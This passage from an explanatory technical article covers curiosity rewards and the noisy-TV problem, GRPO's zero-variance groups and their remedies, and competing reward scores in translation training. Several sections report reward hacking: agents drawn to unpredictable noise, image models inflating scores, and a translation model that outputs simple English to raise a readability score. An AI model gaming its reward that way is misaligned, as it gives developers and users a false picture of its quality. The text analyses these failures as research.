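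The researchers then put a television in the maze and gave the agent an extra action that switched the television to a random channel. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) likens this action to a remote control. The researchers compared agents with and without the television, using two kinds of network to turn images into features. One was random and fixed. The other was trained to infer the agent's action from the images before and after it. These "inverse dynamics" features should leave out anything the agent can't affect, such as leaves moving in the wind, but they offer less protection here because the agent itself changes the channel.

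The television drastically slowed learning, though some agents still learned to reach the goal consistently if trained long enough. Burda and colleagues showed this with learning curves but did not quantify the slowdown. The late successes make sense because the maze also had an extrinsic reward, so an agent that reached the goal by chance received a reward that could compete with the one from watching the television.

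### Rewarding the decline in error

The problem is much older than this experiment. In *Curious Model-Building Control Systems*, Schmidhuber (1991) pointed out that an agent rewarded for prediction errors, as he had proposed earlier, would focus on whatever is inherently unpredictable. He suggested rewarding the agent for improvements in its model instead.

His system adds a "confidence module", which learns how large the model's error usually is in each situation. After each observation, the program updates the model and the module, then rewards the agent for any fall in the expected error:

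reward = expected error before the update − expected error after it

The two kinds of error are separate here too. Schmidhuber gave these rewards to Q-learning, a value-based method that uses its own prediction errors to learn how much progress each action will lead to.

If the module's estimates are accurate, the expected error for the wall falls from 1 to 0.25 to 0.06, so the agent receives a reward of 0.75, then 0.19, and eventually 1 in total. For the coin, a model that starts by predicting 0 has an average error of 0.5, which falls to 0.25 and stays there. The agent receives a total of 0.25 from the screen over its whole life, whereas under the old reward it received that much for every look.

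Schmidhuber reported a test in a 100-state world where some of its reactions were random and others were fixed. The model's error on the fixed reactions fell up to ten times faster than when the agent moved at random. He didn't report a comparison with an agent rewarded for raw error, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from measuring progress.

A program that measures progress on a single observation can still reward noise. Suppose the model predicts a 0.5 chance of heads, the coin shows heads, and a learning rate of 0.1 moves the prediction to 0.55. The squared error on that same toss falls from 0.25 to 0.20, so the agent receives a reward of 0.05. A tail then moves the prediction back down and produces a similar reward. The agent is rewarded for every toss even though the model's predictions don't improve overall. Averaging over many tosses removes most of this false progress, but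 the agent has to watch them all first.

The method also can't filter out things that are learnable but useless. An agent watching a television that repeats the same film would keep receiving rewards until its model had memorised the film.

How the program measures progress also matters. In another example from Viteri and colleagues, four unknown bits make sixteen possible worlds. The agent can learn all four bits at once, or learn three of them one at a time and never learn the fourth. If the reward is the total change in the probabilities the agent assigns to the sixteen worlds, the first option gives a reward of 1.875 and the second gives 3, because each bit learned separately adds 1. If the reward is the information gained, the first option correctly gives more, at 4 bits against 3.

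### Random network distillation

Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (RND), kept the prediction error as the reward but changed what the agent has to predict. Their method uses two networks. The target network has random weights that never change, so it always turns the same image into the same arbitrary list of numbers. The predictor network learns to output those numbers from the same image, and its squared error is the reward.

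The target might output 0.3 for the picture of heads and 0.8 for the picture of tails. The predictor receives the picture as input, so it doesn't have to predict the toss. After enough examples of each, it outputs the same numbers as the target, and the reward falls to zero. An unfamiliar picture still produces a large error because the predictor hasn't been trained on anything like it.

Burda and colleagues list four causes of prediction error: too few similar examples, randomness in the answer, a model that lacks the necessary information or capacity, and training that fails to find the best fit. Only the first indicates novelty. A fixed target removes the randomness, and a target that the predictor is capable of copying removes the lack of information or capacity, but training can still fail to find the best fit. *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (2025) objects that the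 rate at which the reward fades with repeated visits is not well defined, because it depends on how the network happens to train.

The agent also learns to forecast the game's points and the curiosity reward separately. The curiosity forecast continues past "game over" because the agent can still find new places in its next game. *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration* (2026) credits part of the method's success to this step, which lets the agent act on novelty it expects to reach later.

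The best-known test was Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which rewards can be hundreds of steps apart. RND agents averaged 8,152 points, compared with 4,753 for human players and 2,497 for agents trained with PPO and no curiosity reward. Agents rewarded for failing to predict the next observation averaged only 400. They ended up moving back and forth between two rooms. The environment sometimes repeated the agent's last action at random, so an agent near the doorway couldn't predict which room it would be in next, which made the doorway an unintended noisy television.

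RND did not help everywhere. In Solaris it scored about the same as PPO alone, and in Pitfall! neither found any positive rewards.

It also can't filter out images that are new but meaningless. A coin flip has two possible images, which the predictor can learn, but a screen of static with 200 black or white pixels has about 10^60, so almost every image the agent sees is new. Rare events can have a similar effect. Once the agents had collected the points they could reliably get in Montezuma's Revenge, they often kept jumping back and forth over a moving skull. Burda and colleagues think this may be because dangerous situations are hard to reach and so stay rare in the agent's experience.

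### Noise tests from 2025 and 2026

Hou, An and Du (2025) revived Schmidhuber's idea with larger networks in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*. They train an extra network to predict the error that the previous version of the model would have made. The reward is this predicted error minus the current version's error. For a coin toss, the two errors are the same on average, so the reward averages zero. In a simple test with images of digits, the rewards for predictable and random images both fell to about zero within 150 steps. The noise-filtering method from *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* took about 400 steps.

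They also tested exploration in MountainCar, a simulation of a car in a valley. In the noisy version, an extra action froze the car and replaced the observation with random numbers. The table gives the share of 100 regions that agents visited under four of the seven methods.

| Reward | Without noise | With noise | Relative drop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Learning progress (Hou and colleagues) | 76.5% | 67.0% | 12.4% |
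| Disagreement among several models | 91.2% | 61.0% | 33.1% |
| RND | 45.5% | 28.0% | 38.5% |
| Error in inverse dynamics features | 90.9% | 12.8% | 85.9% |

Noise reduced exploration least for learning progress, but four of the other methods explored more than it did when there was no noise. Learning progress's lead in the noisy version is also uncertain, because there were only five runs and the reported margins were ±14.6 points for learning progress and ±5.0 for disagreement.

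The pattern was similar in a 3D maze with 2,176 positions. The learning-progress agent visited more positions than any other method in both noisy versions, reaching 1,434 when one wall showed random pixels and 1,340 when standing still brought up a random photograph. Without noise, a method that rewards distance from earlier observations visited the most, with 1,276. Other researchers now use traps that the agent triggers itself, like the photograph. In *CIG* (2026), one trap redraws the floor's texture whenever the agent uses its "drop" action.

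Bhaskara and Wang (2026), in *Curiosity-Critic*, subtract an estimate of the error that will remain after training:

reward = current error − estimated final error

For the coin, this is 0.25 − 0.25 = 0. The subtraction resembles Williams's baselines, which leave the best policy unchanged. But it is meant to make the screen a worse choice.

Their test used a grid of 900 cells. Each cell in one half had its own fixed pattern of 200 pixels, and the cells in the other half showed new static on every visit. After 35,000 steps, the researchers measured the model's error on the fixed patterns, averaged over five runs.

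| Method | Final error on fixed patterns |
| --- | --- |
| Raw prediction error | 7.11 |
| RND using the pixels | 6.84 |
| Bonus for rarely visited cells | 5.59 |
| One-step learning progress | 2.94 |
| Random movement | 2.35 |
| RND using the agent's position | 2.22 |
| Current error minus estimated final error | 1.86 |
| The same, with the true final error supplied | 1.74 |

A model that guesses 0.5 for every pixel would have an error of 7.07, so the agent rewarded for raw error had learned essentially nothing about the patterns. The RND results depended heavily on the input. The agent that used pixels was drawn to the static, while the one that used positions did slightly better than random movement because positions repeat. The agent rewarded for one-step progress did worse than random movement, which fits the false progress in the coin example.

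The poor result for the visit bonus is harder to explain. Bhaskara and Wang say that the bonus spreads visits without regard to what the model can learn, but random movement does the same and did far better. Some detail of the training may have caused the poor result.

Their own agent spent 71% of its last 5,000 steps among the fixed patterns, compared with 43% for random movement and 95% for the version that knew the true final error. Bhaskara and Wang have tested the method only on this grid, where random movement is unusually effective because there are no obstacles.

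## Language models whose sampled answers all get the same score

The curious agents generated extra rewards because their tasks rarely supplied any, and language models that train on mathematics or programming problems can face a similar shortage. An automatic checker usually gives 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a model that always fails a problem gets only zeros. Under GRPO, the group-based method from the first section, a model learns equally little from a problem it always solves, where every answer gets a 1.

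### How GRPO turns scores into updates

The AI company DeepSeek introduced GRPO in *DeepSeekMath* (2024) as a cheaper alternative to PPO, because it doesn't need PPO's second network for forecasting rewards. For each prompt, it follows four steps:

1. The model writes several answers, often 8 or 16.
2. The checker scores each answer.
3. The program subtracts the group's mean score from each score.
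4. It divides the results by the standard deviation of the group's scores.

advantage = (score − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose the model writes eight answers and one is correct. The mean score is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.331. The correct answer has an advantage of 0.875/0.331 = +2.65, and each wrong answer has an advantage of −0.125/0.331 = −0.38. Every token in an answer gets that answer's advantage, so the update makes the tokens of the correct answer more likely and those of the wrong answers less likely.

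If all eight answers are correct, their mean score is 1, and both the differences from the mean and the standard deviation are 0. The formula then gives 0/0. Most programs add a tiny constant to the standard deviation, which makes all eight advantages zero, but *Stable-MM-R1* (2026) warns that some implementations can become numerically unstable in this case. The advantages are also zero when all eight answers are wrong.

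The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) includes two more parts in the full method. A clipping rule limits how far an update can push an answer's probability from what it was when the model wrote that answer, and a KL penalty discourages the model from drifting from a reference model. Neither part provides a way to rank answers that received the same score.

### The chance of a tie

If the model solves a problem with probability p and writes G answers independently, the chance that they all get the same score is:

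chance of a tie = p^G + (1 − p)^G

| Chance of a correct answer | Ties with 8 answers | Ties with 16 answers | Ties with 64 answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.8% | Below 0.1% | Below 0.1% |
| 0.7 or 0.3 | 5.8% | 0.3% | Below 0.1% |
| 0.9 or 0.1 | 43% | 19% | 0.1% |
| 0.99 or 0.01 | 92% | 85% | 53% |

Success therefore removes the learning signal. When a model improves from solving a problem half the time to solving it nine times in ten, the share of groups that tie rises from almost none to 43%, although the model still gets the problem wrong one time in ten. Groups in which every answer is wrong also tie and give no signal, but *I-SDPO* (2026) points out that they differ in importance from all-correct groups, because only an all-wrong group means that the model has failed to find a solution.

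Two models with the same average success rate on a dataset can have very different shares of tied groups. If a model solves each problem half the time, 0.8% of its groups of eight answers will tie. If it solves half the problems 99% of the time and the other half 1% of the time, its average is still 50%, but 92% of its groups will tie.

### Counts from datasets and training runs

In *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, Bay and Yearick (2026) estimated how often all the answers in a group tie on Big-Math, a set of 215,608 problems. The dataset records how often Llama-3.1-8B solved each problem in 64 attempts. With groups of eight, the formula gives ties on 44% of the problems, and drawing groups directly from the recorded attempts gives 43%. With groups of 64, the formula still gives 17%.

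Bay and Yearick call 11.2% of the problems irreducible because the model solved them in either all 64 attempts or none. That figure is probably too high, since a model with a 1% chance of solving a problem will still fail all 64 attempts 53% of the time. These figures also describe a fixed model, whereas success rates keep changing during training.

In *No Prompt Left Behind*, Le, Jeon and colleagues (2025) trained two models from Alibaba's Qwen3 family and found that zero-variance groups made up about 30% to 99% of each batch. The 8-billion-parameter model started on problems so hard that it solved fewer than 5% of them per batch, so nearly all its early groups contained only wrong answers. The 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on easier problems, and its share of zero-variance groups rose as it learned to solve the problems.

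*Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), reports that 28–45% of training batches had no useful signal. But its formula measures the share of groups within a batch whose scores have a standard deviation below one millionth, so the figures are better read as 28–45% of groups. Batches with no signal at all would be much rarer. If 45% of groups tie and a batch contains eight independent groups, all eight will tie less than 0.2% of the time.

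The 45% came from the smallest of six Qwen2.5 models and the 28% from the largest. All six trained with groups of eight answers on 500 problems of intermediate difficulty, which the researchers chose to produce mixed results. A less selective set of problems would probably give more ties.

The same researchers found that runs with more ties in their first 100 steps tended to end with lower accuracy (a correlation of −0.785 across 245 runs). The runs also differed in model size, problem difficulty and group size, any of which could affect both ties and accuracy, so the correlation doesn't show that ties lowered accuracy. When the researchers varied only how randomly the model chose its words, more randomness tended to produce fewer ties, but accuracy was highest at moderate randomness.

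### Discarding ties and sampling again

In *DAPO*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe a training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University that discards every group whose answers are all right or all wrong, then samples more prompts until it has a full batch of mixed groups. They call this dynamic sampling. A discarded group would have contributed nothing to the reward-driven update, so the benefit comes entirely from its replacement. If 32% of groups tie, as the formula gives for Big-Math with 16 answers, only about 348 prompts in a batch of 512 contribute. Filling the batch with mixed groups takes about 753 prompts.

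They trained a model with 32 billion parameters and tested it on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems, averaging over 32 attempts at the test. Ordinary GRPO scored 30%. Four other changes raised this to 42%, and dynamic sampling, which they added last, raised it to 50%. This was the largest single improvement, but it amounts to between two and three problems. They did not report how much dynamic sampling adds without the other changes.

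Yu and colleagues say that the extra sampling hardly affected total training time, because the system spends most of its generation time waiting for the longest answers and dynamic sampling reduced the number of training steps. On very hard problems, the extra sampling can take much longer. According to NVIDIA's guide to its implementation, *An in-depth Walkthrough of DAPO in NeMo RL*, the program stops with an error if it can't fill the batch within a set number of rounds.

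Le and colleagues measured this in their own experiments. They also tested GRESO, which uses each prompt's history to predict ties and skips those prompts before the model writes any answers. Their own method, RL-ZVP, learns from the ties. The table compares runs with the same number of updates and gives the average accuracy over six mathematics tests.

| Method | Answers sampled, 1.7B model | Accuracy, 1.7B model | Answers sampled, 8B model | Accuracy, 8B model |
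| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GRPO | 1× | 31.1% | 1× | 49.9% |
| GRPO with dynamic sampling | 2.5× | 32.9% | 5.3× | 49.6% |
| GRESO | 1.6× | 32.4% | 4.0× | 49.0% |
| RL-ZVP | 1× | 33.9% | 1× | 55.1% |

For the larger model, dynamic sampling required more than five times as many answers and gave no improvement. At the start of that run, the model solved about 2% of the problems in a batch, so filling one batch with mixed groups required sampling about 50 times as many prompts. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) also found that dynamic sampling increased computation without improving accuracy. It suggests that the filter may remove a prompt's correct answers and leave only worse ones to compare. But DAPO, as Yu and colleagues describe it, keeps or discards whole groups, so the experiment may have tested a different filter.

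Given these results, the eight-point gain on AIME looks specific to its experimental setup. In Interconnects' *Recent reasoning research*, Lambert recommends being suspicious of any new reinforcement learning method that doesn't roughly double the baseline's result, because tuning other settings could explain a smaller gain. None of the remedies for ties improves on its baseline by that much.

Discarding also does little for the hardest problems. If the model solves a problem 2% of the time, 72% of groups of 16 answers will be tied, and DAPO drops the problem each time that happens. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) criticises DAPO for this and instead varies the number of answers per prompt, giving the model more attempts at difficult ones. *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) keeps dynamic sampling but gives larger advantages to the rare correct answers on hard prompts.

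### Learning from the tied answers

When every answer in a group gets the same score, GRPO has no score differences to learn from, but the scores still show whether the answers were right or wrong. RL-ZVP uses this information directly. It gives each token a positive advantage if all the answers are correct, and a negative or zero advantage if all are wrong. For groups with both right and wrong answers, it uses the usual GRPO advantages.

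The size of the advantage depends on the token's entropy, a measure of how uncertain the model was about which token to write next:

advantage in an all-correct group = 0.1 × token's entropy

advantage in an all-wrong group = −0.1 × (highest entropy in the answer − token's entropy)

Suppose an answer has one token with an entropy of 2, where the model might have taken several lines of reasoning, and another with an entropy of 0.2. Their advantages are +0.2 and +0.02 if every answer in the group is correct, and 0 and −0.18 if every answer is wrong. Le and colleagues wanted to reinforce the decisions that led to success without discouraging the model from trying different lines of reasoning after a failure.

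This might help, for example, when a model solves a problem 90% of the time. Eight correct answers give GRPO no signal, but making them more likely takes some probability away from wrong answers the model could have written. Once the model succeeds every time, making its sampled answers more likely can only favour some correct answers over others, as in the bandit where every action gave a reward of 1. Making eight wrong answers less likely is less informative, because most of the probability may go to other wrong answers.

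The gains depend heavily on the weighting. On three of the tests, the smaller model averaged 49.9% with the full method and 46.8% with GRPO. When Le and colleagues replaced the entropy weights with advantages of +1 and −1, the average was 46.9%, so nearly all the gain disappeared. Changing the factor of 0.1 to 0.05 also removed the gain, and changing it to 0.3 gave a result below GRPO's. For several tests they reported the best score reached during training, which tends to overstate performance. They tested models of up to 8 billion parameters, and only on tasks with right-or-wrong scores.

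### Adding invented scores

The ICML paper's remedy, AVSPO, adds made-up scores to a zero-variance group before calculating the mean and standard deviation. The model writes no extra answers, and the made-up scores only change the advantages of the answers it has already written.

In the simplest case, the program adds one invented score to the group. If all eight answers are correct, it adds a score of 0.5, which lowers the mean to 0.944, raises the standard deviation to 0.157, and gives each real answer an advantage of +0.35. If all eight are wrong, it adds a score of 0.1, and each real answer has an advantage of −0.35. The number of invented scores grows with the share of ties in the batch, up to the size of the group. With six invented scores, the advantages are +0.73 and −0.73.

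The researchers chose 0.1 as a small starting value for the all-wrong case, but its size makes almost no difference. The real scores are all 0, so doubling the invented scores doubles both the mean and the standard deviation, and the advantages stay the same. In effect, the method rewards every answer in an all-correct group and penalises every answer in an all-wrong one, much as RL-ZVP would without its entropy weights. The researchers acknowledge that this biases the updates compared with GRPO's.

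The paper reports that AVSPO reduced the share of ties to 11–18% and raised average accuracy by about 4 to 6 percentage points over GRPO. However, five of the six models did worse on GSM8K, a test of school-level word problems, after training with either method than before. The largest model fell from 89.2% to 71.8% with GRPO and to 77.4% with AVSPO. Part of the average gain therefore comes from AVSPO lowering scores less than GRPO did. The main comparison also leaves out dynamic sampling, so it doesn't show whether AVSPO works better than that method.

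### Keeping a forecast for each prompt

GRPO is vulnerable to ties because its baseline comes only from the current answers. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) instead keeps a running estimate of the model's success rate on each prompt, so the model needs to write only one answer at a time. The estimate works like the lever-presser's forecast from the first section.

If the estimate is 0.9, eight correct answers in a row would all have positive advantages at first, whereas GRPO would give them advantages of zero. The method also scales advantages across the whole batch of prompts, so it doesn't need the spread of scores within a single group.

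A stored estimate goes out of date as the model learns. The method therefore discounts old results more heavily when the model's behaviour has changed more since it last answered the prompt, as measured by KL divergence. This resembles using a higher learning rate when rewards are volatile.

Storing one number per prompt takes little memory, but the estimate is useful only if the model returns to the same prompts. A constant reward also eventually stops being informative, because the estimate rises to match it, as the lever-presser's expectation did. The answers in a group, by contrast, can all get the same score by chance long before the model succeeds every time.

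### How the standard deviation sets the update size

Bay and Yearick also proved an identity that shows how much a mixed group contributes. An answer's slope here means the slope of its log-probability, as in the bandit calculation. With right-or-wrong scores, the GRPO update for one prompt is:

update = group standard deviation × (average slope of correct answers − average slope of wrong answers)

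The example with one correct answer out of eight shows why. The update averages advantage × slope over the group. The correct answer has a weight of 2.65/8 = 0.33, and the seven wrong answers together have a weight of 7 × −0.38/8 = −0.33. Both weights equal the standard deviation, 0.33, in size. The differences between the scores contribute a factor of the standard deviation squared, and GRPO divides by the standard deviation only once, so one factor remains.

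| Correct answers out of 8 | Multiplier in GRPO | Multiplier without the division |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 or 8 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 or 7 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| 2 or 6 | 0.43 | 0.19 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

The multiplier is largest when half the answers are correct and zero when all the answers get the same score. Bay and Yearick describe the standard deviation as the size of the update, which is exact only when the two average slopes differ by 1, as they do in a model with a single adjustable number. In a language model, the size also depends on how different the correct and wrong answers are. The identity applies to the first update on a batch and leaves out clipping and the KL penalty.

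The result also helps in choosing a group size. On a problem that the model solves half the time, 11 answers give 95% of the average update that a very large group would give. On a problem that it solves 5% of the time, it takes 69 answers to reach that level, partly because the answers in a small group so often all get the same score.

### Dropping the division

Liu, Chen and colleagues argue in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) that dividing by the standard deviation gives too much weight to very easy and very hard questions. Their alternative, Dr. GRPO (short for "GRPO Done Right"), only subtracts the mean. It also removes a division by answer length, which had weakened the penalty on each token of long wrong answers.

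The claim about easy and hard questions and the identity are both correct. The division narrows the gap between lopsided and even groups, but lopsided groups still have smaller multipliers. Compared with an even split, a group with one success out of eight has 66% of the multiplier with the division and 44% without it.

For large groups, Dr. GRPO follows the gradient of the average success rate, so a gain of one percentage point counts equally on every problem. GRPO follows the gradient of a transformed success rate, so a one-point gain from a 5% success rate counts 2.3 times as much as one from 50%. Whether this weighting is a bias or a benefit depends on how much the designer cares about the hardest problems.

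Bay and Yearick compared the methods in a simulation of 6,000 prompts, with starting success rates drawn from Big-Math. After 150 steps, GRPO had raised the success rate on the hardest quarter of the prompts to 0.99, compared with 0.88 for Dr. GRPO. Learning was fastest with dynamic sampling added, but this took 3.5 times as many samples. Dropping the division also shrinks every update by at least half at a given learning rate, so slower learning in general could explain part of Dr. GRPO's disadvantage. Each simulated prompt had its own logit, so practice on one prompt could not help with another, whereas in a language model it can.

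*Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calculates that removing the division can make advantages nearly three times smaller with groups of eight, and up to ten times smaller with groups of 64 to 128. A designer who switches methods may therefore need to change the learning rate.

Liu and colleagues reached 43.3% on AIME 2024 with a 7-billion-parameter model and only 27 hours of training on eight processors. The score may also reflect their choice of model, problems and prompt format, so it doesn't isolate the effect of no longer dividing by the standard deviation. The clearest benefit they report is that wrong answers stopped growing longer, which fits with no longer dividing by length.

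### What can move a model when the advantages are zero

*Beyond Variance* (2026) notes that when all the answers in a group get the same score, only the KL penalty updates the model. If the model has moved away from the reference model, the penalty pulls it back even when every answer is correct. The two models are usually identical at the start of training, so the penalty has no effect then. DAPO omits the penalty because its designers expect a model to change a lot as it learns long chains of reasoning.

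Training on the other prompts in the batch also changes the network, so a problem that gets eight wrong answers now may get one correct answer the next time it comes up. Even if the scores tie within every group in a batch, the parameters can still change a little, because common optimisers such as AdamW carry over momentum from earlier batches and may also shrink the parameters slightly at each step.

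Answers that tie on correctness may also get different total scores, as with the grader in the first section that gave extra points for a neat layout. A penalty for long answers can have the same effect.

### Near ties

When answers are scored only as right or wrong, the scores in a group are either all equal or clearly different. Many tasks have no checker that can score answers this way, so a second model, called a reward model, gives each answer a score that can take any value. Exact ties are then rare, but scores can be almost equal, and GRPO magnifies these small differences when it divides by the standard deviation of the group's scores.

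| Four scores | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantages in GRPO | Advantages without the division |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.699, 0.700, 0.701, 0.702 | 0.7005 | 0.00112 | −1.34, −0.45, +0.45, +1.34 | −0.0015, −0.0005, +0.0005, +0.0015 |
| 5.5, 6.5, 7.5, 8.5 | 7 | 1.12 | −1.34, −0.45, +0.45, +1.34 | −1.5, −0.5, +0.5, +1.5 |

The gaps between the scores are a thousand times larger in the second set, but GRPO gives both sets the same advantages. The tiny constant in the denominator does little to prevent this. If it is 0.0001, it reduces the advantages in the first set by only about 8%.

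The effect can be greater when one score differs from the rest. If seven answers score 0.700 and one scores 0.701, the advantages are −0.38 and +2.65, the same as if the model had solved a problem once in eight attempts. A difference of 0.001, which could be an error in the reward model, then counts as much as the difference between a right answer and a wrong one.

Random errors of this kind do limited harm on average because they favour different answers each time and largely cancel, though they still make training less stable, as in the bandit's random walk. Consistent errors are worse. For example, a reward model might give slightly higher scores to images with bright colours. If the images in a group are otherwise equally good, brightness alone determines their advantages, and the division turns a tiny preference into full-sized updates towards brighter images.

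The remedies for exact ties don't detect this problem. NVIDIA's filter keeps any group whose standard deviation is above zero, and the ICML paper's measure counts a group as healthy if its standard deviation is above one millionth. The group with scores from 0.699 to 0.702 passes both tests.

Dropping the division helps most when a batch contains both near ties and groups with large differences. In the table, the near tie then has only a thousandth of the influence of the other group. If every group is a near tie, dropping the division helps less, because AdamW divides its steps by the recent size of the gradients, which restores much of the lost size.

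### Ranking images in pairs

*Pref-GRPO* (2025) attributes reward hacking in image generation to these magnified differences. In reward hacking, a model that draws pictures from written descriptions can learn to raise its scores without making better pictures. The paper calls the inflated advantage of a barely higher score an "illusory advantage".

Its remedy replaces the scores with comparisons. A model compares the images in a group two at a time, and each image's reward is the share of its comparisons that it wins. The program then subtracts the mean from each reward and divides by the standard deviation, as before.

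*Pref-GRPO* lists two benefits, a wider spread of rewards and less sensitivity to small errors in the scores. The wider spread can't explain any improvement in the advantages, because dividing by the standard deviation removes it. If the judge ranks four images consistently from best to worst, their win rates are 1, 0.67, 0.33 and 0. Normalisation turns these into +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34, the same advantages as for the scores from 0.699 to 0.702.

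Any improvement must therefore come from the judge ordering the images more reliably. This is plausible, because judging which of two images better fits a description may be easier than giving each a precise score. Inconsistent judgements can also cancel out. If the judge prefers the first of three images to the second, the second to the third and the third to the first, each image wins half its comparisons, so all the advantages are zero.

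Comparing every pair in a group of eight takes 28 judgements instead of eight scores. The win rates also discard how much better one image is than another, so a narrow win counts as much as an obvious one. If the judge consistently prefers bright colours when two images are otherwise equal, the brighter image will win, and normalisation will give that preference its full effect.

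## A translation model that pursued readability over accuracy

Designers often score a model's answers separately for each quality they want, then train the model on the total. The score that varies most among the answers has the most influence on how the total ranks them.

In *MO-GRPO*, Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) showed this with English-to-Japanese translation. They wanted accurate translations that children and non-native speakers could read easily, so they added two automatic scores. The accuracy score came from BLEURT, a neural network that compares a translation with a reference translation. The readability score came from jReadability, a measure of how easy a Japanese text is to read.

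They used GRPO with groups of eight answers to train three models of about 3 billion parameters each. Sarashina specialises in Japanese, while Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2 are general models from Alibaba and Meta. They then used GPT-4o-mini to compare each model's translations from before and after training, based on both accuracy and readability. They did not use these comparisons in training. A result of 50% means neither set of translations did better overall.

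| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Readability before | Readability after | Judge's preference for the trained model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sarashina | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.86 | 66.0% |
| Qwen | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.74 | 53.0% |
| Llama | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.90 | 35.6% |

After training, all three models produced more readable but less accurate translations. The judge still preferred the trained versions of Sarashina and Qwen. Only Llama ended up worse than it started.

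Some of Llama's output was no longer in Japanese. Given a passage about how technology had changed people's lives over the past decade, the trained model produced a simpler English sentence. The sentence contained no difficult Japanese words and scored 0.99 on jReadability. It scored 0.57 on BLEURT, even though the model hadn't translated anything.

For the same passage, a version of Llama trained with the researchers' alternative method wrote Japanese that scored 0.40 for readability and 0.69 for accuracy, a total of 1.09, compared with 1.56 for the English sentence. So GRPO was raising the reward it had been given. It also produced a higher average total across the test set than the other two methods tested, for all three models. The total was a poor proxy because the readability score didn't measure whether the text was Japanese, and because a large gain in readability could make up for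 a loss of accuracy.

### Why the more variable score dominates

GRPO's subtraction and division don't change how the answers in a group compare with each other, so a score's correlation with the advantage is the same as its correlation with the total.

The covariance of one score with the total is that score's own variance plus its covariance with the other scores. If the scores are uncorrelated, only the variance remains. To get a correlation, we divide by both standard deviations:

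correlation with advantage = score's variance / (score's standard deviation × total's standard deviation)

= score's standard deviation / total's standard deviation

Suppose two uncorrelated scores have standard deviations of 1 and 5. Their variances add to 1 + 25 = 26, so the total has a standard deviation of 5.1. The first score has a correlation of 1/5.1 = 0.20 with the advantage, and the second has 5/5.1 = 0.98.

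Two scores can have unequal spreads even if both are either 0 or 1. If a model solves a problem 5% of the time and keeps its answer short half the time, the standard deviations are 0.22 for the correctness score and 0.5 for the length score. If the two scores are uncorrelated, the advantage has a correlation of 0.40 with the correctness score and 0.92 with the length score.

Ichihara and colleagues report that, across the news texts in their test set, the scores for Llama's translations had a standard deviation of 0.064 for accuracy and 0.205 for readability. If the two scores were uncorrelated, their correlations with the summed reward would be 0.30 and 0.95. This is only a rough guide, because GRPO uses the spread among several translations of one text, not the spread across texts. But the training curves for Sarashina also show more variation in readability than in accuracy.

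Unequal spreads explain why a model might neglect accuracy, but not necessarily why its accuracy would fall. One reason it might fall is that the two scores conflict. Suppose accuracy has a standard deviation of 1, readability has a standard deviation of 5, and their correlation is −0.4, perhaps because simpler wording tends to lose details. The covariance of accuracy with the total score is then 1 − 0.4 × 1 × 5 = −1. The total's standard deviation is about 4.7, so accuracy has a correlation of about −0.21 with the advantage. More accurate translations therefore tend to have lower advantages, and training makes them less likely.

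With these spreads, any correlation below −0.2 has this effect. Ichihara and colleagues found a negative correlation between accuracy and readability during training, but they show it only in a plot, and for a run with their alternative method. Such a conflict therefore probably contributed to the loss of accuracy under GRPO, though we can't calculate how much.

### Normalising each score first

Their alternative, MO-GRPO (short for multi-objective GRPO), calculates a separate advantage for each score and then adds them:

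advantage = (accuracy − mean accuracy) / standard deviation of accuracy + (readability − mean readability) / standard deviation of readability

Each part now has a standard deviation of 1. If the scores are uncorrelated, their sum has a standard deviation of √2, and each score has a correlation of 1/√2 = 0.71 with the advantage. With three uncorrelated scores, each correlation would be 0.58. Multiplying every readability score by 100 would no longer change the advantage.

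The method also helps when two scores conflict. If the correlation between them is −0.4, each still has a correlation of 0.55 with the advantage. With two scores, each score's correlation with the advantage is always positive unless the scores are exact opposites.

The table gives the judge's preference for each trained model over its starting version. It includes Dr. GRPO, which leaves out GRPO's division by the standard deviation.

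| Model | GRPO | Dr. GRPO | MO-GRPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sarashina | 66.0% | 68.4% | 76.8% |
| Qwen | 53.0% | 69.6% | 88.8% |
| Llama | 35.6% | 42.6% | 68.8% |

MO-GRPO did best for all three models. With this method, Llama's accuracy rose from 0.65 to 0.66 and its readability from 0.67 to 0.69. Leaving out the division did not prevent the problem in Llama. We would expect this, because dividing all of a group's advantages by one number doesn't change the balance between the scores.

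The result for Qwen is harder to interpret. MO-GRPO left its average accuracy at 0.67 and raised its readability only from 0.66 to 0.67, yet the judge preferred the trained model 88.8% of the time. The judge may have been responding to something that neither score measures well. The researchers didn't ask people to evaluate the translations, so the evidence that MO-GRPO avoided the obvious failures is stronger than the evidence that it produced much better translations.

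They also tested whether the normalisation has to use each group's own statistics, by instead using a fixed mean and standard deviation for each score, estimated from an older set of translations. This prevented the problem almost as well, so a designer who picks sensible weights for the scores could get much of the benefit with ordinary GRPO. But the spread of the scores differs between kinds of text, such as news and social media, so fixed weights may suit some prompts better than others.

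Larger models lost little or no accuracy. GRPO made the output of a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters more readable without reducing its accuracy. In a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, accuracy fell only from 0.59 to 0.57.

### Closing the loophole

Ichihara and colleagues repeated the experiment with English-to-Chinese translation and a different readability score. This time they measured how often Llama's output was in the wrong language, then trained the model again with a large penalty for output that wasn't Chinese.

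| Method | Not Chinese, no penalty | Not Chinese, with penalty | Judge's preference, no penalty | Judge's preference, with penalty |
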